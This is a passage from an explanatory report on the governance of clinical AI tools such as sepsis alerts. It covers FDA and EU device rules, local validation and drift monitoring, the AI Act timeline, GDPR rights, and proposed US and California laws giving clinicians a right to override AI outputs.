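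| Software that predicts how many beds will be free tomorrow | Not a device | Not a device |
| A diagnostic tool that a hospital builds for its own patients | Unsettled, because the FDA has mostly regulated companies that sell tools | No CE mark needed if the hospital meets several conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs |

A tool that does not need approval can still affect care. For instance, a forecast of free beds that no device regulator has examined might lead managers to discharge a patient earlier than her nurse thinks safe.

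In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Great Britain's rules derive from older EU directives, under which developers could place much decision software in the lowest risk class and declare its compliance themselves. The MHRA has said it intends to move more software into higher classes, which would require outside assessment. It also runs the AI Airlock, a scheme for testing how AI devices might meet regulatory requirements, and in September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. These reforms are still being planned, but stricter duties on manufacturers to monitor devices after sale have been in force in Great Britain since June 2025.

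### Does it work here?

Even a thorough review before sale can't show whether the sepsis alert will work in the hospital that buys it. One reason is that the right score threshold differs widely from one health system to another, as Wong and colleagues found.

The remedy is local validation, in which a hospital tests a tool on its own patients before anyone acts on its output. The software runs silently while staff treat patients as usual, as in the Boston study by Tuttle and colleagues. Analysts then compare the scores with patients' outcomes, choose a threshold for alerts, and check groups such as dialysis patients separately, because an overall average can hide differences between groups. Estimates for small groups are uncertain, however. If only ten dialysis patients developed sepsis during the trial and the alert caught six, its true catch rate in that group could plausibly be from about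 30% to 85%.

No general federal rule requires American hospitals to measure the accuracy of every AI tool they use. England comes closer, because the NHS standard DCB0160 requires organisations that deploy health software to identify its hazards, reduce the risks and have a named clinical safety officer oversee the work. But a hospital could meet that standard without measuring how often a sepsis score is right.

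NSW Health's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, an Australian evidence brief, proposes that each hospital keep a register of its AI tools. The register would record each tool's version, deployment date, last review, authorised users and training data, as well as its local validation results and how it compared with existing care. A nurse who suspected that the sepsis alert had got worse could then at least check whether the hospital had installed a new version last month. The brief cautions that many of the measures it collects are expert suggestions that no health system has tested.

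### Watching for drift

A tool that passed its local test can become less accurate without anyone changing it. The hospital may admit older patients, a laboratory may replace its equipment, or doctors may start ordering a blood test earlier. These are examples of drift, in which the patients or data no longer resemble those the developer used to build the model, and its performance changes as a result.

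Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, argue that the usual system for reporting device problems is poorly suited to drift because it was designed for distinct events, such as a device failure that injures a patient. A model that misses slightly more sepsis each month may never cause such an event. They want minimum standards for how often hospitals check for drift, which patient groups they examine separately and how much decline should trigger a response. Their article is a viewpoint and doesn't test whether these standards would help, but simple arithmetic supports their concern.

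At the rates in the Boston study, a hospital with 1,000 stays a month would have about 33 patients a month who develop sepsis, and the alert would normally catch 62% of them, or about 20. Chance alone would move the number caught between roughly 15 and 26 from month to month. If drift cut the true catch rate to 50%, the alert would catch 16 or 17 patients in a typical month, which is still within that range and could be mistaken for chance.

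Over six months the hospital will have 198 sepsis cases. An alert still performing at its old rate should catch between about 109 and 136 of them, while the degraded one will catch about 99. By then the decline will be fairly clear, but the alert will have missed about 24 more patients than it would have at its old rate. Smaller hospitals would have to wait longer to see the decline or pool their results with others.

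Counting alerts gives a faster warning of some faults. The same hospital would expect about 140 flagged patients a month, so it would notice a fall to 100 at once. The cause might be that the software had stopped receiving a laboratory result. A steady count doesn't rule out a fault, since the alert could be flagging the same number of patients but the wrong ones. The hospital therefore needs to check both the number of alerts and the patients' outcomes, and someone must have the authority to change or suspend the tool when the figures are bad.

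### Changing an approved model

Developers can respond to drift by retraining the model on newer data, but if the tool is a medical device, the regulator may not have reviewed the retrained version. In the United States, a developer generally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the original product, so that the developer can release the updates it covers without a new application for each one. The plan describes the changes the developer expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. A plan for a sepsis alert might allow yearly retraining on data from participating hospitals, provided the new version catches at least as many cases in a fixed test set without raising more false alarms. The plan wouldn't cover an update that failed these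 conditions or that also started predicting kidney failure.

Yang and colleagues call these plans an important advance, but note that they suit planned and bounded changes. They help less with large general-purpose models, because a supplier revising the underlying model or a hospital adapting the tool can change its behaviour in ways the developer did not foresee. The EU's AI Act similarly requires no new assessment for changes that the developer specified at the first one. Significant changes to a certified device may also need a notified body's approval under device law.

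### Compliance: bias, incidents and accreditation

Much of the remaining oversight concerns whether the hospital can show that it uses the tool lawfully, for example under American anti-discrimination law. A federal rule adopted in 2024 required hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts, by May 2025, to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. For the sepsis alert, a hospital would ask the supplier whether age or sex affects the score. The hospital would also be wise to compare missed cases across groups, because a model can disadvantage people through other information that correlates with race or income.

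Under FDA rules, hospitals must also notify both the agency and the manufacturer within ten working days if a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. In the EU, manufacturers report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days. These rules work better for a broken infusion pump than for a sepsis alert, whose failures are harder to notice. If the alert fails to go off and a patient gets antibiotics six hours late, staff may never connect the delay with the software. The device-reporting rules also don't apply if the tool isn't classified as a device.

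Accreditors address AI tools that medical device law does not cover. The Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. The guidance covers both clinical and administrative AI, and recommends that hospitals put named people in charge of AI, check tools for bias, train staff and monitor performance after deployment, paying closer attention to tools that more directly affect clinical decisions. It also encourages confidential reporting of AI safety problems so that hospitals can learn from one another.

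The guidance is voluntary, but hospitals may still follow it because the federal government accepts Joint Commission accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets the conditions for treating Medicare patients, and managers are used to preparing for the organisation's inspections. However, an inspector could not withdraw accreditation simply because a hospital ignored the guidance. Hospitals also may not have the analysts to monitor for drift, as the guidance recommends.

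### The European timetable after the digital omnibus

The AI Act applies in addition to European device law. An AI system that is itself a medical device is "high-risk" under the Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it, so a sepsis alert in class IIa or above would normally qualify. High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Hospitals will also have duties, including keeping the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

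None of those high-risk requirements applies yet. The omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Developers who follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the law.

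The dates that matter most to hospitals are now these:

- **27 July 2026.** Developers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The earlier version of this duty, which the omnibus softened, required them to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- **2 December 2027.** High-risk rules begin for uses on a separate list in the Act, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients.
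- **2 August 2028.** High-risk rules begin for AI in medical devices.
- **2 August 2030.** Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, which may bring in many tools at publicly run hospitals.

The Act otherwise gives older tools a broad exemption. A developer that lawfully sold one copy of a sepsis alert before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A private hospital could install the alert for the first time in 2029, and the Act's high-risk rules would not cover it. Device law and the GDPR would still apply.

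Even the 2028 date may not hold for medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving them from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside each product's own safety law, whereas almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, and equivalent requirements have to come through the product's own law instead.

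The European Parliament backed the move by a large majority in March 2026, according to Medical Device Network, a trade publication. Member states preferred to keep both sets of rules, and MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, acknowledged that their position prevailed in the omnibus. Medical devices therefore remain in Section A. The proposal is still part of a separate revision of device law. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that Parliament was due to vote on that revision in December 2026. The member states would also have to agree before it could become law.

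The industry argues that two overlapping sets of rules make companies prove much the same thing twice. The omnibus already partly addresses this by letting the Commission limit AI Act requirements where device law protects people equally well. The argument against moving devices is that the Act addresses problems specific to AI, and a gap could open if device law did not adopt all of the Act's requirements.

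### What the checks put out of a clinician's reach

Even if the hospital has done all this well, a nurse on the kidney ward may still believe that the sepsis alert is wrong about dialysis patients. To check, she would need to know how many of the last 50 dialysis patients it flagged had sepsis. Privacy rules permit her to open the records of patients she is treating, but that permission doesn't cover browsing the records of 50 others on her own initiative. The access log would show that she had. HIPAA lets hospitals use records to review the quality of care, but the hospital decides who carries out the review. She needs someone with access to run the count for her, or to give her the results without patients' names.

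She will also find it hard to inspect the model. Suppliers often treat their code and training data as trade secrets, and the NSW Health brief notes that many models are based on unpublished data from a single institution. A regulator may have seen more, but has to protect commercial secrets in the developer's file. The FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears. A nurse can use them to learn what a tool is for and how it performed in testing, though not necessarily how it performed in patients on dialysis. There may be no summary for a tool that never needed clearance.

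A hospital can measure how often a model is wrong, as Tuttle and colleagues did, without seeing its code. Secrecy makes it much harder to establish why the model was wrong, for instance whether it treats a dialysis patient's usual blood results as signs of infection. A nurse with good local figures can make a strong case against using the alert on her ward, but she may be unable to say what the supplier should fix.

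Even if a hospital agrees with a clinician's objection, it can't simply change an approved model. In the EU, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system will take on the developer's legal duties once those rules apply, and device law already has a similar rule for people who alter a device. In the US, regulators could also treat a hospital that retrained a cleared product as a manufacturer. These limits make sense because the evidence for a sepsis alert applies to a particular version. If every ward adjusted the model after each complaint, nobody would know how well any of the versions worked.

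The hospital has more freedom over how it uses the model. It can change who receives an alert, stop using the tool on one ward or, within the limits the supplier sets, raise the threshold. It can also rewrite the protocol, so it would not need a regulator's permission to resolve Hart's objection to giving a dialysis patient two litres of fluid.

Beebe's objection, that the algorithm had not allowed for leukaemia, would have to go to the supplier. To act on it, the supplier might need new data, new tests and perhaps a new clearance, all for a problem that affects a small share of its customers' patients. The EU's exemption for older tools will give developers another reason to refuse, because they can keep the exemption by leaving a flawed design alone. A developer that significantly redesigns its tool after August 2028 to answer clinicians' objections will have to meet the AI Act's requirements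 in full.

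## Do oversight laws already let clinicians challenge AI?

Most of the provisions in hospital AI law that seem to let clinicians challenge AI are duties that developers, hospitals and clinicians owe to regulators. American device law refers to professionals who can "independently review" a recommendation. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and the GDPR lets people contest some automated decisions. Whether a nurse could use any of these provisions depends on who holds the right, whom they hold it against, what information they receive, and what happens if someone ignores it. A nurse who wants to enforce something against her employer will usually do better with older laws on whistleblowing and nursing practice.

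### "Independently review": a condition for developers

The American phrase comes from the last of the four conditions that exempt clinical decision support software from device regulation. The agency's current reading of all four is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

- **No images, signals or patterns.** The FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern. Vital signs taken at a routine visit generally don't qualify, but hourly heart rate and oxygen readings do, so software that uses them to spot a deteriorating patient is a device.
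- **Medical information.** The software may use the kind of information that clinicians discuss with each other or with patients, such as a laboratory result or a radiologist's written report.
- **Recommendations, not orders.** A list of possible treatments passes, while a specific diagnosis or instruction fails. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA will not enforce device rules as long as the software meets the other conditions.
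- **Independent review.** The clinician needs to know what the tool is for, which data it used, how the developer built and tested it, and what is known or missing about this patient. She also needs enough time to consider all this.

The FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It takes the diagnosis, test results and demographic details from the patient's record and compares them with practice guidelines. The clinician can see which guidelines it used, how the patient matches their criteria and whether any expected data were missing. The decision isn't urgent, so a kidney specialist would have time to notice that the software had no recent potassium result, or that it relied on an outdated guideline, and choose a different treatment.

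Another example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly states who should use it and for which patients. Again, the decision is not urgent. But the clinician can't tell which facts the software took from the record or which ones most influenced its suggestions. She also doesn't know how the training cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity, so she can't judge whether the test results apply to her patients.

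A sepsis alert still fails the conditions, however good its explanation, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. The FDA adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the latest revision moved urgency from the third condition to the fourth without defining "time-critical". Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can escape enforcement, but Faruq and Deoras's FDA slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), show that the same software fails the fourth condition if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA's examples don't make clear how it would treat a tool that predicts events a week ahead.

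The condition gives clinicians useful information, but no right to it. A developer that doesn't want to disclose how its mammogram software works can apply for clearance as a device instead. The condition also concerns what the developer intends, so a hospital could buy the exempt kidney software and order its doctors to choose the first treatment on the list. The exemption does least for nurses who respond to urgent alerts, because the law leaves the tools that issue those alerts to the FDA. In May 2026 the agency cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis tool, which the company describes in Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring* as the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to be cleared. Clearance gives a nurse some assurance that the tool works, but no right to reject its alerts.

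### The source attributes

The American rule that came closest to equipping clinicians to challenge AI is about to disappear. It belongs to a programme in which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic record software. Developers join voluntarily, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of American hospitals use certified software, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

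ONC (2024) revised the certification requirements for decision support. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that, from January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to show its users 31 "source attributes". These covered who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks and limits, training data and performance, and how the developer would maintain it. A nurse who shared Beebe's suspicion about leukaemia might have found in them that the developer had never tested the tool on such patients, which would be a much stronger objection than suspicion alone.

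Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the requirement applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, so a hospital that bought a separate alert or built its own did not get the same guarantee. A nurse also can't learn from general facts about a model why it flagged the patient in front of her, though those facts could support a later complaint about the tool.

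In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove the attributes, which it calls an AI "model card", along with the related duty to manage the tools' risks. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that it did so because nobody had shown that the model cards were clinically useful and because removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because developers had been under the requirement for less than a year, which is little time to show whether the cards help.

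The final rule came on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC had significantly scaled back its plans, cutting 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that it still removed the model cards. Most of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect in late December 2026, and the remaining amendments take effect on 1 January 2027.

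Developers may keep publishing the information voluntarily, and hospitals can demand it in their contracts, though a small hospital tied to one supplier has little bargaining power. Ending the requirement matters most for a sepsis alert that comes with the hospital's record software and has never had FDA clearance, because its developer soon won't have to provide a model card either.

### The AI Act: able to disregard, but allowed to?

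Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people a hospital assigns to do this must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system or to disregard its output, and to stop it safely.

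For a sepsis alert, that might mean a screen that shows the readings behind the score, lets the nurse dismiss the alert, and does not order fluids automatically. This design would not have settled the argument in Henderson, because Hart objected to the hospital's protocol, and Article 14 is about the system's design.

Article 26 requires hospitals to follow the developer's instructions and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority requirement is the most promising one for clinicians. If a hospital makes a nurse responsible for overseeing the alert but punishes her for disregarding it without a physician's permission, it would be hard to argue that she has the necessary authority.

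However, the same article lets hospitals organise oversight as they see fit. A hospital could assign it to the physician in charge of each ward, and the nurses who receive most of the alerts would then have no special authority under the Act. This may be sensible when the decision is about a drug that only a physician can prescribe, but it is less sensible when only the nurse has seen the patient.

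Article 26 also gives clinicians' reports some legal weight. If a hospital has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, the hospital must suspend the system's use and tell the developer and the national authority. Suppose a nurse reports in writing that the alert has led to three dialysis patients receiving too much fluid. Her report makes it much harder for managers to say later that they had no reason to think there was a risk, although she can't order the hospital to switch the alert off.

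Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but only if the workers will be "subject to" it. This rule clearly covers software that ranks nurses' performance, but it is doubtful whether it covers software that scores patients and sends alerts to nurses. Even where the rule applies, it gives workers no vote on whether the system is used.

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, argue on ethical grounds that human oversight of outputs is not enough. They want clinical judgement to take priority over the system, forced automation to be banned, and clinicians to keep authority over the decision, because someone has to take moral responsibility for the patient and software cannot. One can accept this and still doubt that every clinician should have the final word, since a nurse and a physician may both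 feel responsible and disagree. But the paper does identify a gap in the Act, which requires that staff be able to override the system but does not give each of them permission to do so.

None of this helps anyone yet, because the high-risk rules won't apply to AI medical devices until August 2028.

### Rights that belong to patients

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation to people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions, not to clinicians. If a decision significantly affects someone in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in it and its main elements. The right covers only systems on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject*, reads this as excluding AI medical devices, which would rule out most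 diagnostic tools. The list does include emergency triage, so a patient whom software had placed too low in the queue might be able to demand an explanation, but the article doesn't say that anyone has to reconsider the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR goes further, giving people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are narrower for health data, where the hospital generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The hospital must also have safeguards, and if it relies on consent, these include the patient's rights to have a person intervene, to give her point of view and to contest the decision.

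These rights belong to the person whose data the system uses to make a decision about them. When a sepsis alert scores a patient, the rights belong to the patient, so a nurse who disagrees with the score cannot invoke Article 22. She could invoke it only if software made a significant decision about her, such as cutting her shifts.

The word "solely" is the main difficulty for patients. Van Kolfschooten distinguishes between three levels of automation:

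| Level | Example | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Assisting | Software classifies a skin lesion, and a doctor looks at both the image and the classification before deciding | Normally not, because the doctor decides |
| Partly automated | Software sorts scans into positive and negative, and a doctor sees only the borderline ones | Arguably yes for a patient whose scan no doctor saw |
| Fully automated | An insulin system adjusts the dose from sensor data by itself | Probably, if the effect on the patient is significant |

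A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a clinician signs it. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires meaningful human involvement, by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that only calculated scores and left lenders to decide whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

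If a hospital requires staff to start treatment whenever the sepsis score passes a threshold, and they almost always do, a patient could argue that the score was the decision and the nurse merely carried it out. The ruling concerned credit, and courts may not extend it to medicine, where a clinician normally examines the patient as well. But the argument is stronger when clinicians have less freedom to depart from the score. A hospital that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore has a reason to give staff that freedom and to keep evidence that they sometimes use it.

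Where Article 22 applies, the patient can also ask for meaningful information about the logic of the decision, but no law discussed here gives a nurse a comparable right. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that the company must explain intelligibly how the system used the person's data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which decides how much to disclose.

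If the doctor actually makes the decision, patients have to rely on their ordinary rights. They can refuse treatment, but van Kolfschooten points out that this does not entitle them to a human decision or to an alternative without AI. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, proposes to fill that gap by giving patients rights to know what AI does in their care, to choose or contest it, and to get meaningful human involvement. Yu would require clinicians to have enough information and opportunity to alter, suspend or reverse the AI's decision, so the hospital would owe patients a clinician who can override the AI.

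This is an attractive way to justify the power because it rests on the patient's safety and not on professional status, but it would be harder to use in practice. Yu acknowledges that in an emergency there may be no time to offer a choice, that unconscious patients can't choose, and that patients, relatives and clinicians may disagree about whether to use the AI. The woman in Henderson was very ill when Hart objected on her behalf, so a right that only she could invoke might have come too late.

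### Questioning as a professional duty

Professional regulators make clinicians responsible for speaking up. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, applies its ordinary standards to AI and holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with it. Those standards require doctors to act if equipment, policies or systems put patients at risk, and to raise the concern if they can't fix the problem themselves. Because the duty covers policies, it applies even when an alert is accurate but the protocol attached to it is dangerous.

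The Nursing and Midwifery Council's Code places a similar duty on nurses in Britain, who must act without delay if they believe patients are at risk, and escalate the concern if necessary. Nurses who manage others must also protect them from victimisation after they raise a concern. A charge nurse who punished a colleague for questioning an alert could therefore have to answer to the Council.

American rules vary by state. California's standards of competence require a registered nurse to act as the patient's advocate, which includes trying to change decisions that go against the patient's interests or wishes. So Beebe, who feared discipline for departing from the sepsis protocol, also had a professional duty to object if she thought following it would harm her patient.

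She could reconcile the two by calling the physician, as UC Davis says its nurses should. In general, these standards require a clinician to raise objections and question a tool, but they don't require anyone to accept her objections or show her how the tool works.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues, who want clinicians to have more authority, also hold that if a tool demonstrably reduces errors, declining to use it without justification is a failure of professional responsibility. A doctor's duty to question AI requires a reason specific to the patient, so she does not meet it by dismissing every sepsis alert because most are false.

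### What can a clinician enforce?

The provisions differ most in what happens if someone ignores them:

| Provision | Who can rely on it | Who must comply | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device exemption | Developers, to avoid device regulation | Developers who want the exemption | The FDA can treat the software as an unauthorised device |
| US source attributes, until the repeal takes effect | Users, who can read them | Developers of certified software | ONC can require corrections or withdraw certification |
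| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The staff a hospital assigns to oversight, indirectly | Developers and hospitals | National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though each country decides how far public hospitals can be liable |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected people, for listed uses | Hospitals | The person can complain to the national authority |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Patients | Hospitals | The patient can complain, sue and seek compensation, and the authority can impose a fine |
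| Professional standards | Regulators | Clinicians | The regulator can restrict or remove the clinician's licence |

Clinicians have some recourse under these laws. Anyone, including a nurse, who has grounds to think that a developer or hospital has broken the AI Act can complain to the national authority, which decides what to do about it. American clinicians can report a device to the FDA, but private individuals can't sue to enforce the federal device statute.

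The strongest protection comes from laws that were not written with AI in mind. The EU's whistleblower directive protects workers who report breaches of many EU laws, and the AI Act extends that protection to reports of breaches of the Act itself. British workers can take their employer to an employment tribunal for punishing them over a disclosure if they reasonably believed that it revealed a danger to health and was in the public interest. California prohibits hospitals from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care. If the managers responsible knew about the complaint and the punishment came within 120 days of it, the law presumes retaliation unless the hospital shows otherwise.

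A clinician can enforce these rights against an employer. They suit someone in Beebe's position who reports that the alerts on her unit are unhelpful. They are less reliable for someone who refuses an instruction, because the hospital can say it is punishing the refusal and not the report.

Texas also bars employers from disciplining a nurse for refusing to do something that would violate the state's nursing law or rules, if she gives that reason when she refuses. A Texas nurse in Hart's position would have had to object that giving the fluids would breach her professional obligations, which is hard to work out while a patient's blood pressure is falling. If she only thought that the alert was probably wrong, the protection might not apply.

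Union contracts can fill part of the gap. Beebe used one to get a formal discussion of the BioButton before UC Davis introduced it, which neither device law nor data protection law would have given her. But contracts cover only the staff who have them, and a meeting with management can't settle a disagreement over one patient on a night shift. Bills such as California's AB 1979 are meant to address such disagreements directly.

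## What would a legal right to override AI contain?

In October 2025, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced a bill, S. 2997, that would give American clinicians an explicit right to reject an AI tool's output. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* would also make employers train their clinicians, consult them, and pay damages if they punish a clinician for an override. LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a page on a legislative tracking site, lists three sponsors, all Democrats. As of the end of August 2026, the page showed no action since the bill went to the Senate's health committee on 9 October 2025. Unless it becomes law first, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

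California got further in 2026, when its legislature passed two bills sponsored by the California Nurses Association, a union affiliated with National Nurses United. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have barred employers from retaliating against staff for overriding AI, and signed AB 1979, which requires employers to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' professional judgment.

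### Whose judgment counts?

The federal bill would require every employer that uses clinical decision support to adopt and follow a policy on overrides. The policy must let a clinician override an output promptly if, in her judgment at the time, the override is appropriate for the patient. She must be acting within her scope of practice. This wording would help a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert in several ways:

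- **She decides.** A rule that she needs a physician's approval first, which is how Beebe understood the rules at UC Davis, would conflict with the bill.
- **Hindsight doesn't count.** A blood test that comes back positive the next morning doesn't make the override improper.
- **The override only has to be appropriate.** She need not show that following the alert would have been negligent, which helps when there is more than one acceptable way to treat the patient.

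A clinician may also override an output to comply with the law, including civil rights law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, describes a 2007 tool that could raise this issue. The tool estimated whether a woman who had previously had a caesarean could safely attempt a vaginal birth. A 2017 study found that it predicted success less often for Black and Latina women than for similar white women, and doctors performed more caesareans on them as a result. An obstetrician who set the prediction aside for a Black patient could rely on this part of the federal test.

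The scope-of-practice condition is the easiest part of the test for a hospital to dispute. A hospital could argue that its sepsis protocol is a standing order from its physicians, and that a nurse who departs from it is practising medicine. That argument is strong if she gives a different drug, but weak if she examines the patient and concludes that the alert is false. Declining to draw blood, as Beebe might have done, falls in between. Each state defines a nurse's scope of practice, so the federal bill might protect an override in one state and not in another.

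The bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" an AI output, which creates another difficulty. Hart refused fluids that the protocol required, so his employer could argue that he had not overridden any output. If the software had recommended the fluids, the same refusal would clearly count as an override. A hospital could therefore narrow the right by moving instructions out of the software and into a protocol. The bill also requires that outputs not replace clinicians' independent judgment, which might rule out a protocol that goes straight from alert to treatment, but its main protection from punishment applies only to overrides.

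### Training and a committee

Employers would have to tell clinicians which AI tools are in the workplace and that clinicians may override them. Training would cover how to use each tool, when and how to override it, how the developer built it and from what data, and its limitations, including possible bias. The model cards that ONC is removing cover some of the same information, but the federal bill would also apply to tools that a hospital bought separately or built itself.

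Each employer would also need a committee on its decision support tools, with at least as many non-managers as managers and a place for any union representing the clinicians. The committee would meet at least once a quarter, advise on policy and report its findings. The employer would have to review those reports and any other feedback from clinicians, including patterns of wrong or biased outputs that staff often override.

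This would give Beebe a way to raise her complaint that the sepsis alerts on her unit were unhelpful. But the employer only has to review what it receives. It does not have to change the tool, explain a refusal or answer by a deadline. The bill also does not give the committee a right to the performance figures it would need to test the complaint. Nor does the committee have to meet before the hospital adopts the tool, and by then the hospital may have signed a multi-year contract.

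The bill makes no exception for small employers. A family doctor who employs one nurse and uses a program that checks prescriptions against guidelines would need a committee that meets every quarter. Exempting employers below a certain size would fix this without weakening hospital committees.

### The cost of punishing an override

The federal bill bars an employer from taking an "adverse employment action" against a clinician for making a permitted override. The term covers dismissal, suspension, discipline, retaliatory investigations, heavier schedules, poor performance reviews and the loss of a doctor's right to admit patients. This breadth matters because a hospital can discourage overrides without dismissing anyone, for instance by giving a nurse more night shifts. A separate rule protects people who complain about a violation, help with an investigation or discuss a possible violation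 with a colleague.

Two departments would enforce the bill. The health department's Office for Civil Rights would handle complaints about missing policies, training or committees. The Department of Labor would handle retaliation and could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for a repeat violation.

A clinician could also sue over retaliation without waiting for the Department of Labor. A court could award up to three times her losses. It could add between $5,000 and $20,000 for each punished override, and between $10,000 and $100,000 for each act of retaliation against someone who complained. The court could also give her job back temporarily while the case continues, which would help a nurse who can't afford a year without pay. An employment contract that requires private arbitration could not stop her from suing. The right to sue covers only retaliation, so she could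 not sue merely because the hospital had no committee.

For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill borrows its burden of proof from a federal law that protects airline workers who report safety problems. A worker must show that the protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the worker anyway. This favours the worker, because employers often have more than one reason for disciplining someone.

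The protection is against employers, not patients. A clinician whose override harms someone can still face a malpractice claim.

### How the legislature narrowed AB 2575

Assembly member Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026. The March text used almost the same test as the federal bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 2575* (2026), it would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker for overriding an output, or asking to, if she judged within her scope of practice that the override was appropriate. Amendments in April and June changed most of the bill. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) contains the June text.

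| | Early April | After the April amendments | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information about tools** | Staff and affected patients receive details, including who funded a tool and what data it uses, 90 days before a hospital first uses it | Staff only, with no details of funding | Staff can ask for a list of tools and a summary of each one |
| **Notice of the right to override** | Staff may override if they judge it appropriate for the patient | Staff may override if they judge it necessary to meet the standard of care | None, but the bill declares that state policy favours workers' freedom to use their judgment |
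| **Retaliation** | Barred for an override, a request to override, or compliance with an approved tool | Barred if "based solely on" an override or reliance on an output | The same, for decisions within the worker's scope of practice |
| **Replacing judgment** | Employers may not use technology to replace or limit professional judgment | No such ban | No such ban |

The word "solely" did the most to weaken the protection. If a hospital suspended a nurse both for dismissing an alert and for failing to record her reason, the suspension might be lawful because the override was only one of the grounds. Hospitals expect staff to document what they do, so a manager who wanted a second ground could often find one in the paperwork.

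The April amendments also dropped the protection for asking to override AI. If Beebe had asked a physician to approve an exception and her employer had punished her for asking, the early text would have explicitly protected her. Under the June text, she would have had to argue that asking was part of using her professional judgment, even though she had not overridden anything.

The change in April from "appropriate for the patient" to "necessary to meet the applicable standard of care" would have mattered in cases like Hart's. If doctors would accept either a large or a smaller volume of fluid, the standard of care may permit both. A nurse might then reasonably judge the smaller volume appropriate for her patient but be unable to claim that the standard required it. In June, this notice was removed from the bill.

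The disclosure duties were probably removed too. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) shows that by 28 August the bill's official title no longer mentioned the Health and Safety Code, where those duties would have gone. The title still mentioned the Labor Code, for the retaliation rule, and the Civil Code, for a clause on who is liable when AI causes harm. Both houses passed the bill on 31 August, according to GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *AB 2575* (2026).

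### The case for AB 2575

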